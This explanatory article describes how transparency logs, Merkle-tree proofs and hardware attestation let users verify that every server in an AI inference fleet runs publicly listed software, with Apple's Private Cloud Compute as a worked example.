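# Transparency logs for attesting whole fleets of AI servers

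## Attesting one server, and why a fleet is harder

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot rewrite without readers being able to detect the change. Web browsers already rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, reports that more than 10 billion certificates have been logged this way. Some AI providers now also use logs to publish every version of the software that runs on the servers handling their users' prompts. A user's device can then refuse any server whose software is missing from the log.

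Many AI models are too large for a phone or a laptop, so the prompt travels to a data centre, where it sits unencrypted in a server's memory while the model works on it. Encryption on the network and on disk doesn't protect it there, and an administrator with enough privilege can normally read the memory. Confidential computing is the general name for hardware features that block this access. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing among the services that use them, and mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. By November 2026 OpenAI was testing the approach, as Miller reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), and smaller providers such as NEAR AI, Phala and Venice were already selling it.

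### Digests, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic digest is a short, fixed-length string that a hash function computes from data of any size. The same data always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives an unrelated digest, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A 48-byte digest can therefore identify a disk image of many gigabytes.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer uses a private key to make signatures, and anyone can use the matching public key to check them but not to forge them. A certificate is a signed message stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. A reader who starts with one trusted key can follow a chain of certificates to accept keys they didn't know before.

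A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. On current server processors, this area is usually a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server, still schedules the protected one and allocates its memory, but the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Some graphics processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can join the protected area, which makes the technique usable for large models. Garcia-Tobin and Knight explain in *Elevating Security with Arm CCA* that administrators can still manage the work in progress but can no longer read or alter it. Administrators can also switch it off, so no TEE guarantees that a service stays up.

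Isolation alone is of little use to a remote user. A provider could claim to use a TEE but run an ordinary server, or run a real TEE with software that forwards every prompt elsewhere. The user therefore needs evidence of what the machine loaded.

### One attestation from boot to check

An attestation is a statement of what software and configuration a machine loaded, signed by a key rooted in the machine's hardware. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, is a good example because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it in full and notes that the Intel and Arm equivalents differ mostly in naming and in details of the firmware interface. The node is the server, or the protected virtual machine, that will process a user's request. The client is the software on the user's device that decides whether to send it.

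The work starts when the node boots. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, assembles the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time and keeps a running digest as it goes. For page *i* the new value is

*D*ᵢ = SHA-384( *D*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page *i*), address, page type, access permissions )

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value feeds into the next, so the final one depends on every byte and also on where and in what order the pages went in. That final digest is the node's measurement. In a typical launch it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the small file system used at start-up, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It leaves out whatever the machine loads afterwards from disk or from the network, unless the measured software does its own checking. A common arrangement is for the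 kernel to verify each disk block against a digest that the measurement already covers.

The client then challenges the node by sending a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The node computes a digest of the nonce and the public key it will use to encrypt the connection, and passes the result to the Secure Processor, which accepts 64 bytes of such data. The Secure Processor puts those bytes into a report of about a kilobyte, along with the measurement, the firmware versions and various settings, and signs the report. The signing key is unique to the chip and its firmware version because the chip derives it from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture.

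The 64 bytes need both the nonce and the connection key. The nonce rules out a report signed earlier, but the values in a newly signed report may still date from boot, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards body's reference text on remote attestation. The connection key rules out a relay, in which a provider fetches a genuine report from an honest node and presents it on behalf of a different machine.

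The client then checks the report. It follows the certificates from AMD's root key down to the key that signed the report, and it should carry its own copy of the root key, since a network attacker could replace a downloaded one. It also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates and verifies the signature. These steps establish only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, so the client must also check the contents: debugging must be off, the firmware must be no older than a minimum version, the 64 bytes must match the nonce and the connection key, and the measurement must equal an expected value. If any check fails, the client sends nothing. Garcia-Tobin and Knight expect producing and checking a report to take a few milliseconds, fast enough to do on every connection.

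A measurement identifies software but doesn't show how good it is, so a node that boots a backdoored image will still produce a valid report of that image. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) gives this as the main reason attestation needs public review as well. Attestation also depends on the chip being secure. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of an older AMD generation, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips.

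### The problem of expected values

The last check compares the measurement with an expected value, which Birkholz and colleagues call a reference value. Their architecture gives the supplier of these values a role of its own. In practice the supplier is typically the software vendor, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) observes. In the usual workflow, described by Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022), developers compile and measure the application on their own premises and ship it, and the checking party keeps a list of the values that count as genuine. This is awkward for an AI service, because the provider supplies the values on that list and is also the party that attestation is supposed to check.

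A user could try to avoid relying on the provider by downloading the source code, reading it, building it and computing the measurement. The build would have to be reproducible byte for byte, which a timestamp or an unpinned dependency can prevent. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider the whole plan impossible even for an expert, because reviewers still find critical flaws in code many years after its deployment and cloud services change too fast. Weekly updates are common, and some are urgent security patches that cannot wait for every user to review them. At the AI provider NEAR AI, for example, Miller reports that teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every image since July 2026, amounting to dozens.

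If a service ran on a single server whose software never changed, a user could verify it once and rely on the result. A fleet, meaning all the nodes that serve one AI service, is harder to verify because several releases (published versions of the software) may be in service at once, and the provider's own equipment routes each client to only a few nodes. The number of nodes adds little difficulty, since ten thousand nodes that boot the same image in the same configuration all produce the same measurement. Different configurations can produce different measurements, for instance because AMD's calculation includes the number of virtual processors, but even a mixed fleet produces only a handful per release.

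The load balancer chooses which server handles each request, and there are good reasons for it to treat users differently. Tinfoil, a company that sells attested AI inference, documents a router that avoids overloaded nodes and can send requests with the same opening text to the same node to reduce repeated computation. Tinfoil runs the router in a TEE and has the client verify it. Without these precautions, users can't tell whether their requests are being routed for efficiency or for surveillance.

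Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider, possibly under pressure from a local authority, builds a variant of its service that secretly copies the user's input to a third party. The provider signs the variant as a security update and directs one person's requests to a node that runs it. The hardware reports the variant's correct measurement, and the service's answers look the same as before. If the provider has also added that measurement to the list of acceptable values it gave that person's client, every check passes. All the other users could compare their lists with one another and find no discrepancy.

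### Three places to get the values

The simplest option is for the client to trust the provider, either by downloading its current list or by accepting any image that carries its signature. AMD's hardware supports the second method directly. The owner of an image can sign its expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor refuses to complete a launch that does not match. The report includes a digest of the owner's key, so the client only needs to keep a list of approved signers. The provider can then ship a weekly release by signing its measurement, without any action by users, and a patch can protect everyone as soon as the nodes restart. But the client learns only that the provider approves of the software. The provider could also approve a variant built for one victim, and no outsider would have a record of it.

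Anyone who wants more than the provider's word has extra work to do each time something changes. *Transparency has value*, an essay by an engineer who works on confidential computing at Google, describes this problem for cloud customers whose protected virtual machines depend on the cloud company's firmware. Such a machine may restart at any time on different signed firmware that the company's verification service accepts but the company has not yet announced. Customers who run their own verification service keep encountering measurements they have never seen.

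The expected values can also be compiled into the client, as they are in the journal application solstone. Its confidential processing service runs model work that is too heavy for the user's own machine on protected hardware in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the journal checks AMD's signature, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted and separate evidence from the graphics processor before it sends anything, even a login credential. It compares the results with values built into the installed open-source release and has no fallback if a check fails. The company therefore cannot make its users' applications accept additional values without publicly releasing a new version. This improves on a downloaded list, but it moves part of the problem to the application's distribution, since a user who received a doctored copy would lose this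 protection.

This approach delays fixes, because every change to the server software needs a matching client release and people install updates when it suits them. In November 2026, solstone put a new image into service to fix two security flaws, one in the kernel and one in the way the model server loads media. The old image kept running with both flaws while journals updated, and either image could serve even a fully updated journal. That is tolerable when releases are occasional. But if the server software changes every week and the provider wants to keep serving clients up to eight weeks out of date, it must keep nine images running, the oldest of which lacks eight weeks of fixes. Otherwise, it must cut off everyone who is slow to update.

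Compiled-in values also fail when nodes have to check one another. If node A's software contains B's measurement and B's contains A's, then updating A changes A's measurement, so B has to be updated too. That changes B's measurement, so A has to be updated again. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) treats this regress as a problem in its own right. Solstone avoids it because checking goes only one way, from the journal to the server. Tinfoil's router checks the model nodes behind it, but its measured code hardcodes a source repository name for each model, and that name stays the same between releases.

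The remaining source is a public log. The provider enters each release in the log before any node runs it, and the client accepts a measurement only if it comes with proof that the log contains it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices, follows this rule. Tinfoil's client software fetches the expected measurements on each connection from Sigstore, a public logging service for software, because rebuilding from source every time would be too slow. The data can pass through Tinfoil's own servers because the client checks its signatures.

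With weekly releases, the provider adds one log entry per release, and the client makes a short extra check without installing a new version. Reading the entries takes more work. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to have the resources for audits, but everyone relies on the same record, so a few readers can serve all users. Because they can audit after deployment, an urgent patch need not wait for them. This also leaves time for an attack. The provider in the earlier example could log its malicious variant on Monday and have the victim's conversations by Tuesday. Doing so would leave a permanent public entry signed by the provider, and the argument for logs assumes that few providers would take that risk. Solstone's developers list a public log outside their own control as planned work, with no date yet.

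All of this assumes that the victim's client and the auditors see the same log. Shiina and colleagues warn that an operator could show conflicting histories to different readers, or replay an older history that was once valid. They add that detecting either requires parties other than the operator, or trusted code that the operator cannot alter.

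## How an append-only log proves what it contains

A client that accepts only logged software has to check that a node's release is in the log without trusting the log operator. For a single AI service, the client could easily download the whole log, since ten years of weekly releases come to about 520 entries. Other logs are far too big for this. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, the largest logs of web certificates gathered about two billion entries in four years, and Apple's log of messaging keys receives more than that every week. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which lets a client check one entry among a billion with less than a kilobyte of data.

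### Hashing in pairs

The simplest way to commit to a list is to hash all of it into a single digest. Any change to the list would change the digest, but a client checking one entry would need all the others to recompute it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in stages. The log operator hashes each entry to produce a leaf, hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one digest remains. This digest, called the root, depends on every entry and on their order.

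The exact definition comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 specification for logs of web certificates. Write *H* for the hash function, ‖ for joining two strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 for single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The root of a log with one entry *e*₀ is

root(*e*₀) = *H*( 0x00 ‖ *e*₀ )

and the root of a log with *n* entries, for *n* greater than 1, is

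root(*e*₀ … *e*ₙ₋₁) = *H*( 0x01 ‖ root(first *k* entries) ‖ root(remaining *n* − *k* entries) )

where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*. The rule for *k* settles the shape of the tree when the entries don't pair off evenly. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. Anyone who has the same entries in the same order will therefore compute the same root. The usual hash function is SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long.

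The two prefixes prevent one kind of forgery. Without them, a log holding two entries with leaf digests *L*₀ and *L*₁ would have the root *H*(*L*₀ ‖ *L*₁). A dishonest operator could then claim that the log held only one entry, the 64-byte string *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁. The root would be the same, so it would no longer identify the contents of the log. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with 0x00 and the input for an interior digest always starts with 0x01, so the two inputs can never be the same. This protects second-preimage resistance, the property that, given one input, nobody can find a different one with the same digest.

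An entry can contain any data, but large files are awkward. Trillian's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to Google's software for running logs, recommends keeping such files elsewhere and logging only their digests. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, logging measurements of the code and publishing the software images separately.

### An eight-entry log, worked by hand

Suppose a provider has logged eight releases, *e*₀ to *e*₇, counting from zero as the specification does. The tree looks like this:

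```
                      R
             /                 \
            P                   Q
        /       \           /       \
       A         B         C         D
     /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
    L0   L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7
```

The operator computes it from the bottom up:

- Leaves: *L*₀ = *H*(0x00 ‖ *e*₀), and likewise up to *L*₇ = *H*(0x00 ‖ *e*₇)
- Pairs: *A* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₀ ‖ *L*₁), *B* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₂ ‖ *L*₃), *C* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₄ ‖ *L*₅), *D* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₆ ‖ *L*₇)
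- Halves: *P* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *A* ‖ *B*), *Q* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *C* ‖ *D*)
- Root: *R* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*)

Now a client connects to a node that runs release 5. The client already has the root *R*, and the node sends it the entry *e*₅ along with an inclusion proof. The proof consists of three digests, *L*₄, *D* and *P*, which are the ones the client needs on the way up but cannot compute from *e*₅. The client then does four hashes:

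1. *L*₅ = *H*(0x00 ‖ *e*₅)
2. *C* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₄ ‖ *L*₅)
3. *Q* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *C* ‖ *D*)
4. *R* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*)

If the last result equals the root it already had, entry 5 is in the log. The client never needed the other seven entries.

The client uses the entry's number, 5, which is 101 in binary, to work out which side each digest from the proof goes on. Reading the bits from right to left, a 1 puts the digest on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so *L*₄ goes on the left, *D* on the right and *P* on the left. The proof therefore also establishes the entry's position.

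Working backwards from the root shows why an operator can't fake such a proof. The operator can send any three digests, but the client's final hash must be *R*. Nobody can find a second input that gives *R*, so the inputs to that hash must be *P* and *Q*. By the same reasoning, getting *Q* requires the client's previous result to be *C*, and getting *C* requires the leaf to be *L*₅. Only *e*₅ has that leaf, so the operator can't produce a proof that leads to *R* for an unlogged release.

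### Growing the log from four entries to eight

With inclusion proofs alone, an operator could log a malicious release, use it, and later publish a new tree without it. McMillion and Linker (2026) point out in *Key Transparency Protocol* that an operator able to remove entries could destroy the evidence of its own misbehaviour. A client or auditor therefore also checks that each new tree extends the last one it saw.

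Suppose a client last checked the log when it had four entries, and the log now has eight. The first four entries make up the left half of the present tree, so the root the client saved was *P*. The root is now *R*. The consistency proof is a single digest, *Q*. The client computes *H*(0x01 ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*) and compares the result with *R*. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

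If the operator had replaced entry 2 in the meantime, the left half would have a different digest, *P*′, and the new root would be *H*(0x01 ‖ *P*′ ‖ *Q*). The operator would then need a digest *X* such that *H*(0x01 ‖ *P* ‖ *X*) equals that root. That would require finding two inputs with the same digest, which the hash function rules out.

The proof is short because four is a power of two, so the new tree contains the whole old tree as a subtree. Proving growth from three entries to eight takes four digests: *L*₂, *L*₃, *A* and *Q*. The client uses the proof to recompute the old root, *H*(0x01 ‖ *A* ‖ *L*₂), and checks that it matches the one it stored. It then computes *B* from *L*₂ and *L*₃, *P* from *A* and *B*, and the new root *R* from *P* and *Q*. Since both calculations use the same *A* and *L*₂, both trees must begin with the same three entries.

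Doubling the size of a log adds one level to its tree and one digest to a typical inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂(*n*) digests, rounded up. For a billion entries the limit is 30 digests, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes. Laurie and colleagues give a limit for consistency proofs that is one digest higher, or 992 bytes for the same log. The provider with 520 releases would send inclusion proofs of at most ten digests, or 320 bytes, which fit easily alongside an attestation report.

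These savings help only readers who want to check particular entries. A reader who wants to know everything in the log still has to download all of it. They can then recompute the root in a single pass, holding only a few digests in memory at a time, to confirm that the list they received is complete.

### Checkpoints

All of these checks require the client to already have an authentic root. The client gets it from a checkpoint, the log operator's signed summary of the log at a given size. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project, requires three lines in each checkpoint: a name that identifies the log, the number of entries, and the root. The operator's signature follows. The format allows extra lines but discourages them, because monitors cannot audit their contents.

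The client must already have the log's public key, which usually comes with the client software. It verifies the signature on the checkpoint, checks that the checkpoint is consistent with the last one it stored, and verifies the inclusion proof against the new root. A newly installed client has no earlier checkpoint, so on its first connection it can check only the signature and the inclusion proof.

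The specification forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. No technical measure prevents this, since the operator holds the key and can sign anything. But anyone who obtains two such checkpoints with valid signatures from the same log can show them to others as evidence of the violation, and the operator cannot plausibly blame the network.

### Tiles

Early log servers computed each proof on request, and ordinary web caches were of little use because every client asked about a different entry and a different size of log. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, written by the Google team behind Trillian, describes an alternative in which the operator publishes the tree as static files called tiles, each containing a block of neighbouring digests. The client works out which tiles it needs, downloads them and assembles the proof itself.

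In the format that *tiles* (2026) implements, a tile holds up to 256 digests, or 8 kilobytes. It covers eight levels of the tree but stores only the lowest, because the client can compute the others. The eight-entry tree above would fit in a single tile. The tree of the 520-release log is about 17 kilobytes, so a client could keep all of it. For a log with a billion entries, a client with no saved tiles has to download at least four, or tens of kilobytes instead of 960 bytes.

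In exchange, the log becomes much simpler to run. A full tile never changes, so any cache can store it indefinitely. The cache doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a tampered tile would produce the wrong root. The hash formulas and proof checks stay the same.

Web certificate logs have been moving to tiles. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reported that a year-long trial at Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer of certificates, showed that tiled logs were more efficient and easier to run at scale. Two months later, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on February 28, 2026. Let's Encrypt now operates only tiled logs.

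### Log-backed maps

A log is good at proving that it contains an entry but poor at almost every other kind of lookup. A client can't efficiently confirm that the log lacks an entry, or that an entry is the latest one about some subject, because a later entry might always contradict that. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) compares the log with two structures that handle such questions. The first is a verifiable map, which stores a value for each key, as a phone book stores a number for each name.

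The map is also a Merkle tree, but the key determines the position of the leaf. The operator hashes the key with SHA-256, and the result is the number of one of 2²⁵⁶ possible leaves. No computer could store that many, but nearly all of them are empty, and all empty branches of the same height have the same digest. The operator therefore only has to store and hash the branches that contain something. To prove that a key has no value, the operator shows that the leaf at the key's position is empty.

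A map has no short proof that it changed properly from one version to the next. An operator could swap one person's entry for an hour and then put the original back, and neither root would show anything wrong. The log-backed map addresses this by adding one log that records every instruction to change the map, in order, and another that records every root the map has had. An auditor can replay the instructions and check that they produce exactly those roots. transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* notes that the auditor has to rebuild the map for each of its checkpoints, which is too much work for an ordinary client.

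| Task | Log | Map | Log-backed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that an item is present | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Prove that an item is absent | Impractical | Efficient | Efficient |
| Prove the current value for a key | Impractical | Not possible | Efficient |
| Prove that the record only grew | Efficient | Not possible | Efficient, but full correctness needs a complete audit |

Apple uses a log-backed map for iMessage. The map's keys stand for users' phone numbers and email addresses, and its values contain the encryption keys of their devices. If someone broke into the key directory and substituted a false encryption key, the victim's devices could detect the change. The devices also check consistency proofs themselves, whereas Apple says WhatsApp's comparable system leaves this to outside parties.

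Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* names this map as a model for its log of server software, in that Apple can't remove a release undetected once it has signed it into the log. A Private Cloud Compute client needs only a plain log for its basic check, which is whether a node's measurements match a release in the log. A map would help if the client also had to know which release was the newest, or whether a release was missing from a list of withdrawn ones.

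### From web certificates to software

Transparency logs came into wide use because of a weakness in how browsers identify websites. A browser trusts many certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, and any of them can normally issue one for any site. An authority that makes a mistake or is broken into can give an attacker a valid certificate for somebody else's site, and the site's owner may never see it. Certificate Transparency, in operation since 2013, puts certificates into public logs. This gives owners a chance to find certificates they didn't request and have them revoked, though it doesn't stop authorities from issuing them.

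Laurie and colleagues describe the tree as essentially the history tree that Crosby and Wallach had proposed earlier, with a different treatment of trees that are not full. The new element was a requirement that browsers could enforce by refusing certificates without evidence of logging, which gave every certificate authority a reason to log.

The evidence that a web certificate was logged has usually been a signed timestamp, which is weaker than an inclusion proof. The log returns the timestamp when an authority submits a certificate, as a promise to add the certificate within a set period, and somebody then has to check that it was added. For Apple's devices to trust a log, that period can be at most 24 hours for the older type of log and one minute for tiled logs. An AI provider has less need for such promises, because it releases software far less often than authorities issue certificates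 and can wait for the inclusion proof before it starts any node. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building logging into web certificates as well, partly because quantum-resistant signatures are so large.

The Go checksum database applied the design to software. Go programs rely on modules, which are packages of code that other people publish. The database logs a digest for each version of each public module, and Go's standard tools check the code they download against it. If an attacker, or the module's own author, serves altered code to one developer under an existing version number, the digests won't match and the download fails. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes such an entry as a package, a version and a hash. An entry in a log of AI server releases has nearly the same form. The client on the user's phone does the checking,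 as Go's tools do for the developer, but the software it checks runs on someone else's machine, so it needs attestation to learn the digest.

### The exact guarantee

If a checkpoint has a valid signature and both proofs verify against it, then the release is at a specific position in the log that the checkpoint describes. That log also still contains, in the same order, everything that was in the log when the client last checked it. This holds even if the log operator is dishonest, as long as the hash function is sound.

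Like an attestation, the proofs don't show whether the release is honest. Logs often accept questionable entries on purpose. Trillian's guide describes a log as a way to observe entries rather than police them, and recommends loose checks on submissions so that faulty items are recorded with their signer's name. The proofs also don't guarantee that anyone can read what an entry refers to. An operator could delete an entry's content and keep only its leaf digest, and every proof would still verify. A monitor that requests the full content would find it missing, but a client checking a different entry would not.

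The proofs also don't show whether other people have the same checkpoint. Valsorda defines a transparency log as a list that is append-only and "globally consistent", but the tree alone secures only the first property. An operator can maintain two trees and sign checkpoints for both, and every proof from either tree will verify. Showing people conflicting histories in this way, which Shiina and colleagues warn about, is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that such a log defeats their auditing mechanisms, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism exposes the conflict. Eijdenberg and colleagues say that a log makes it possible to detect split views efficiently, which is correct provided that the victim's client and an auditor compare their checkpoints.

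## From many attestations to one claim about the fleet

An attestation links a node to a measurement, and an inclusion proof links that measurement to a public log. A conforming client always requires both before it sends a node any data. These checks show that the client's own requests went to publicly listed software, but they show nothing about the thousands of nodes it never contacts. If every client applies the same rule, their separate checks together support the general claim that every node that received data from a conforming client ran publicly listed software.

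The claim rests on six premises.

| | Premise | One way it could fail | Tested under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hardware reports measurements truthfully | An attacker extracts a chip's signing key and forges reports | *Recording which machines belong to the fleet* |
| 2 | The measurements cover all code that matters | A node downloads and runs a script that nobody measured | *Linking a running image to its source and signer with Rekor* |
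| 3 | Clients send data only to nodes whose measurements are in the log | A web browser connects without checking any attestation | *Browsers that cannot check attestation*, below |
| 4 | All clients see the same log | The operator shows one victim a second log | *Split views and how gossip detects them*; *Preventing split views with witnesses and attested ledgers* |
| 5 | Competent people inspect the entries | A backdoored release sits in the log and nobody reads it | *Who monitors the log and what they can find* |
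| 6 | The attesting machine is one the provider guards | A genuine server stands in an attacker's workshop | *Recording which machines belong to the fleet* |

If a node received data from a conforming client, the client had found the node's measurement in the log. All clients see the same log, so the public can find the measurement too. The hardware reported accurately, so the node loaded software with that measurement. The measurement covers all the code that matters, so no unlisted program could have touched the data. This reasoning holds regardless of the size of the fleet or which client connected to which node.

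This reasoning does not depend on inspection, because a release can be both publicly listed and malicious. Users still need inspection because a list of software that nobody has examined gives them little protection. The conclusion also does not cover physical security, yet a person with a probe on a server's memory might read prompts from a node that runs listed software and reports it accurately.

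### The check in Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute began in 2024 on servers that Apple built around its own chips. On that hardware the check has four steps:

1. Apple adds a release to the log. The entry holds measurements of the code, and the binaries can follow later.
2. A node boots the release. It can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular node, and nothing can add to the list while the node is running. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, holds the private key that decrypts requests and prevents anyone from copying it. The node's attestation joins the matching public key to the measurements.
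3. The user's device asks for nodes and receives details of a small set of them. It checks that each one has a valid certificate and that its attested measurements match a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each node that passed. Cryptographers call this wrapping the key. Any of the chosen nodes can unwrap it and answer, while the load balancers in between cannot.

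*The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), an outsider's account of the system, emphasizes that the phone checks what the server is running before it discloses anything. The phone doesn't keep checking afterwards, but relies on the server's own ban on new code to keep the attestation accurate while the server processes the request.

Step 2 raises a problem if Apple approves code for each node individually. Two nodes that boot the same release would then hold different signed approvals, and a digest of the whole approval would match nothing in the log. Apple's security guide addresses this in an appendix on converting a node's boot ticket into a release. The appendix is listed in the guide's table of contents, as captured by ConductAtlas, a service that archives changes to company documents. The conversion has to discard whatever is specific to one machine,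 so that thousands of tickets reduce to one log entry. Two other appendices cover the attestation bundle, which is the evidence a node presents, and the protocol for communicating with the log.

That list comes from a revision that ConductAtlas (2026) dates to July 7, 2026, and it also bears on whether the measurements cover everything that matters. Apple says the attestation includes all code on the node, and in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* it offers up to $100,000 for a way to execute unattested code. But the guide also describes settings that operators can change, and assets that nodes can download, between restarts. Because a setting can change what a program does without changing its code, an inspector has to work out what the code would do under every value it accepts, and the log entry alone isn't enough to determine that.

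On Apple silicon, relying on the hardware's attestations means trusting Apple. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in *PCC* (2024) and judged that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Mortensen traces the dependency to how Apple generates the keys. He describes a hypothetical failure in which many nodes share a private key, or an outsider can guess one, and forged evidence then passes every check on the phone.

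The objection is weaker for the newer part of the fleet. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components an attacker could use to leak user data, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One vendor's stolen or misused key would not be enough to forge the attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the fleet. Apple alone approves the software, so Google cannot add a release that Apple's devices would accept.

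Apple also writes the client. A background program on the phone, privatecloudcomputed, enforces the log check. Apple has released the program's source code under a restrictive licence, so outsiders can read the rule that a conforming device should follow. A phone update that dropped this rule would invalidate the argument, and the log of server software would not record the update.

### Target diffusion

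Neither the log nor the attestation protects against a node that someone has physically broken into. Apple's threat model includes an attacker who can extract data that a node is processing. Apple tries to make such attacks expensive by checking the hardware before a node enters service. It also tries to prevent a successful attacker from choosing whose data reaches the compromised node, a defence it calls target diffusion.

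The load balancer sees only a request's metadata, which includes little more than the model the request needs and does not identify the user. The device must still prove that it is entitled to use the service. An ordinary login would identify its owner, so the device uses a blind signature. Apple signs a value it cannot see, and the device later reveals the value together with the signature. Apple can then check that the credential is genuine and unused without learning which device obtained it. Mortensen compares this to buying coins at an arcade and then using them in a machine, where a coin doesn't show who bought it.

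Requests go through a relay that another company operates (Mortensen identifies it as Cloudflare), so Apple's equipment receives the relay's network address instead of the user's. The relay can't read the requests. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer traffic by address.

If Apple gave one person a unique public key for encrypting this traffic, every request encrypted with that key could be linked to them, whatever the relay hid. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple counters this by publishing its advertised keys in its transparency log. Anonymity in routing therefore also depends on all clients seeing the same log.

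Wrapping the key for only a few nodes limits the damage further. Suppose the fleet has 20,000 nodes and the load balancer offers each request 40 of them, chosen uniformly at random. A single compromised node could then decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. A person who sends 100 requests has about an 18% chance of exposing at least one of them, but the attacker can't choose who is exposed. If devices wrapped each key for the whole fleet, the same node could decrypt every request the attacker intercepted.

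An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the compromised node in every set. Apple responds that the selection can be audited statistically. In the example, a node should appear in about one in 500 requests, so devices that compared their sets would quickly notice one that appeared every time. Smaller distortions would be harder to find, because the load balancer legitimately favours nodes that are ready for work.

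Target diffusion removes the user's identity from the routing but does not change the prompt. If someone asks for help with a letter that contains their name and address, anyone who can read the request can identify them.

### Twenty thousand nodes, three releases

Suppose the same fleet is partway through an update. Release 41 runs on 14,000 nodes, release 42 on 5,500, and release 43, which the provider is still testing, on 500. The log has an entry for each release.

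A phone asks for nodes and gets 40. On average, 28 of them run release 41, 11 run release 42 and one runs release 43. The phone has to check 40 certificates and 40 attestations, but these contain at most three different sets of measurements, so it needs at most three inclusion proofs. In a log of 520 entries, three proofs come to at most 960 bytes. Everything matches, so the phone wraps its request key 40 times, once for each node.

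If ten of the 20,000 nodes run a variant that the provider has kept out of the log, a phone that is offered one of them wraps the key only for the other 39. Most phones never encounter any of the ten, and they don't need to, because those nodes receive no data from any conforming client as long as the variant stays unlisted.

The clients' 40 checks can support a claim about 20,000 machines because each client checks every node that it gives data to, so any node that no client has checked has received no client data. The same number of checks would not support the claim as a random sample. An auditor who examined 40 nodes at random would have about a 2% chance of including one of the ten, and would usually pronounce the fleet clean.

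The result doesn't show that the fleet has 20,000 nodes or that 14,000 of them run release 41. It also doesn't guarantee that every node runs one of the three current releases. A node still running release 12, with flaws the provider fixed long ago, would also match an entry in the log, and the client would accept it unless a further rule excluded old software.

### Logging releases or logging attestations

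A provider could log every attestation as well as every release. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to do this in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*. Attested DNS, or aDNS, is a version of the internet's naming service that records the evidence each node presents, the policy that evidence had to satisfy, and any web certificates the node obtains.

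The example fleet is assumed to have weekly releases, with one new attestation per node after each release. According to the paper, an AMD attestation and its supporting certificates total 3,125 bytes.

| | Log of releases | Log of attestations |
|---|---|---|
| New entries per release | 1 | 20,000 |
| New entries per year | 52 | 1.04 million |
| Data per year | 2.5 kilobytes of 48-byte digests | 3.25 gigabytes |
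| Longest inclusion proof after a year | 6 digests, 192 bytes | 20 digests, 640 bytes |
| What outsiders learn | When the provider publishes software | Also how many nodes registered, when they did so and what hardware they use |
| What an entry can prove | That the provider listed this software | That a particular node attested to this software at about this time |

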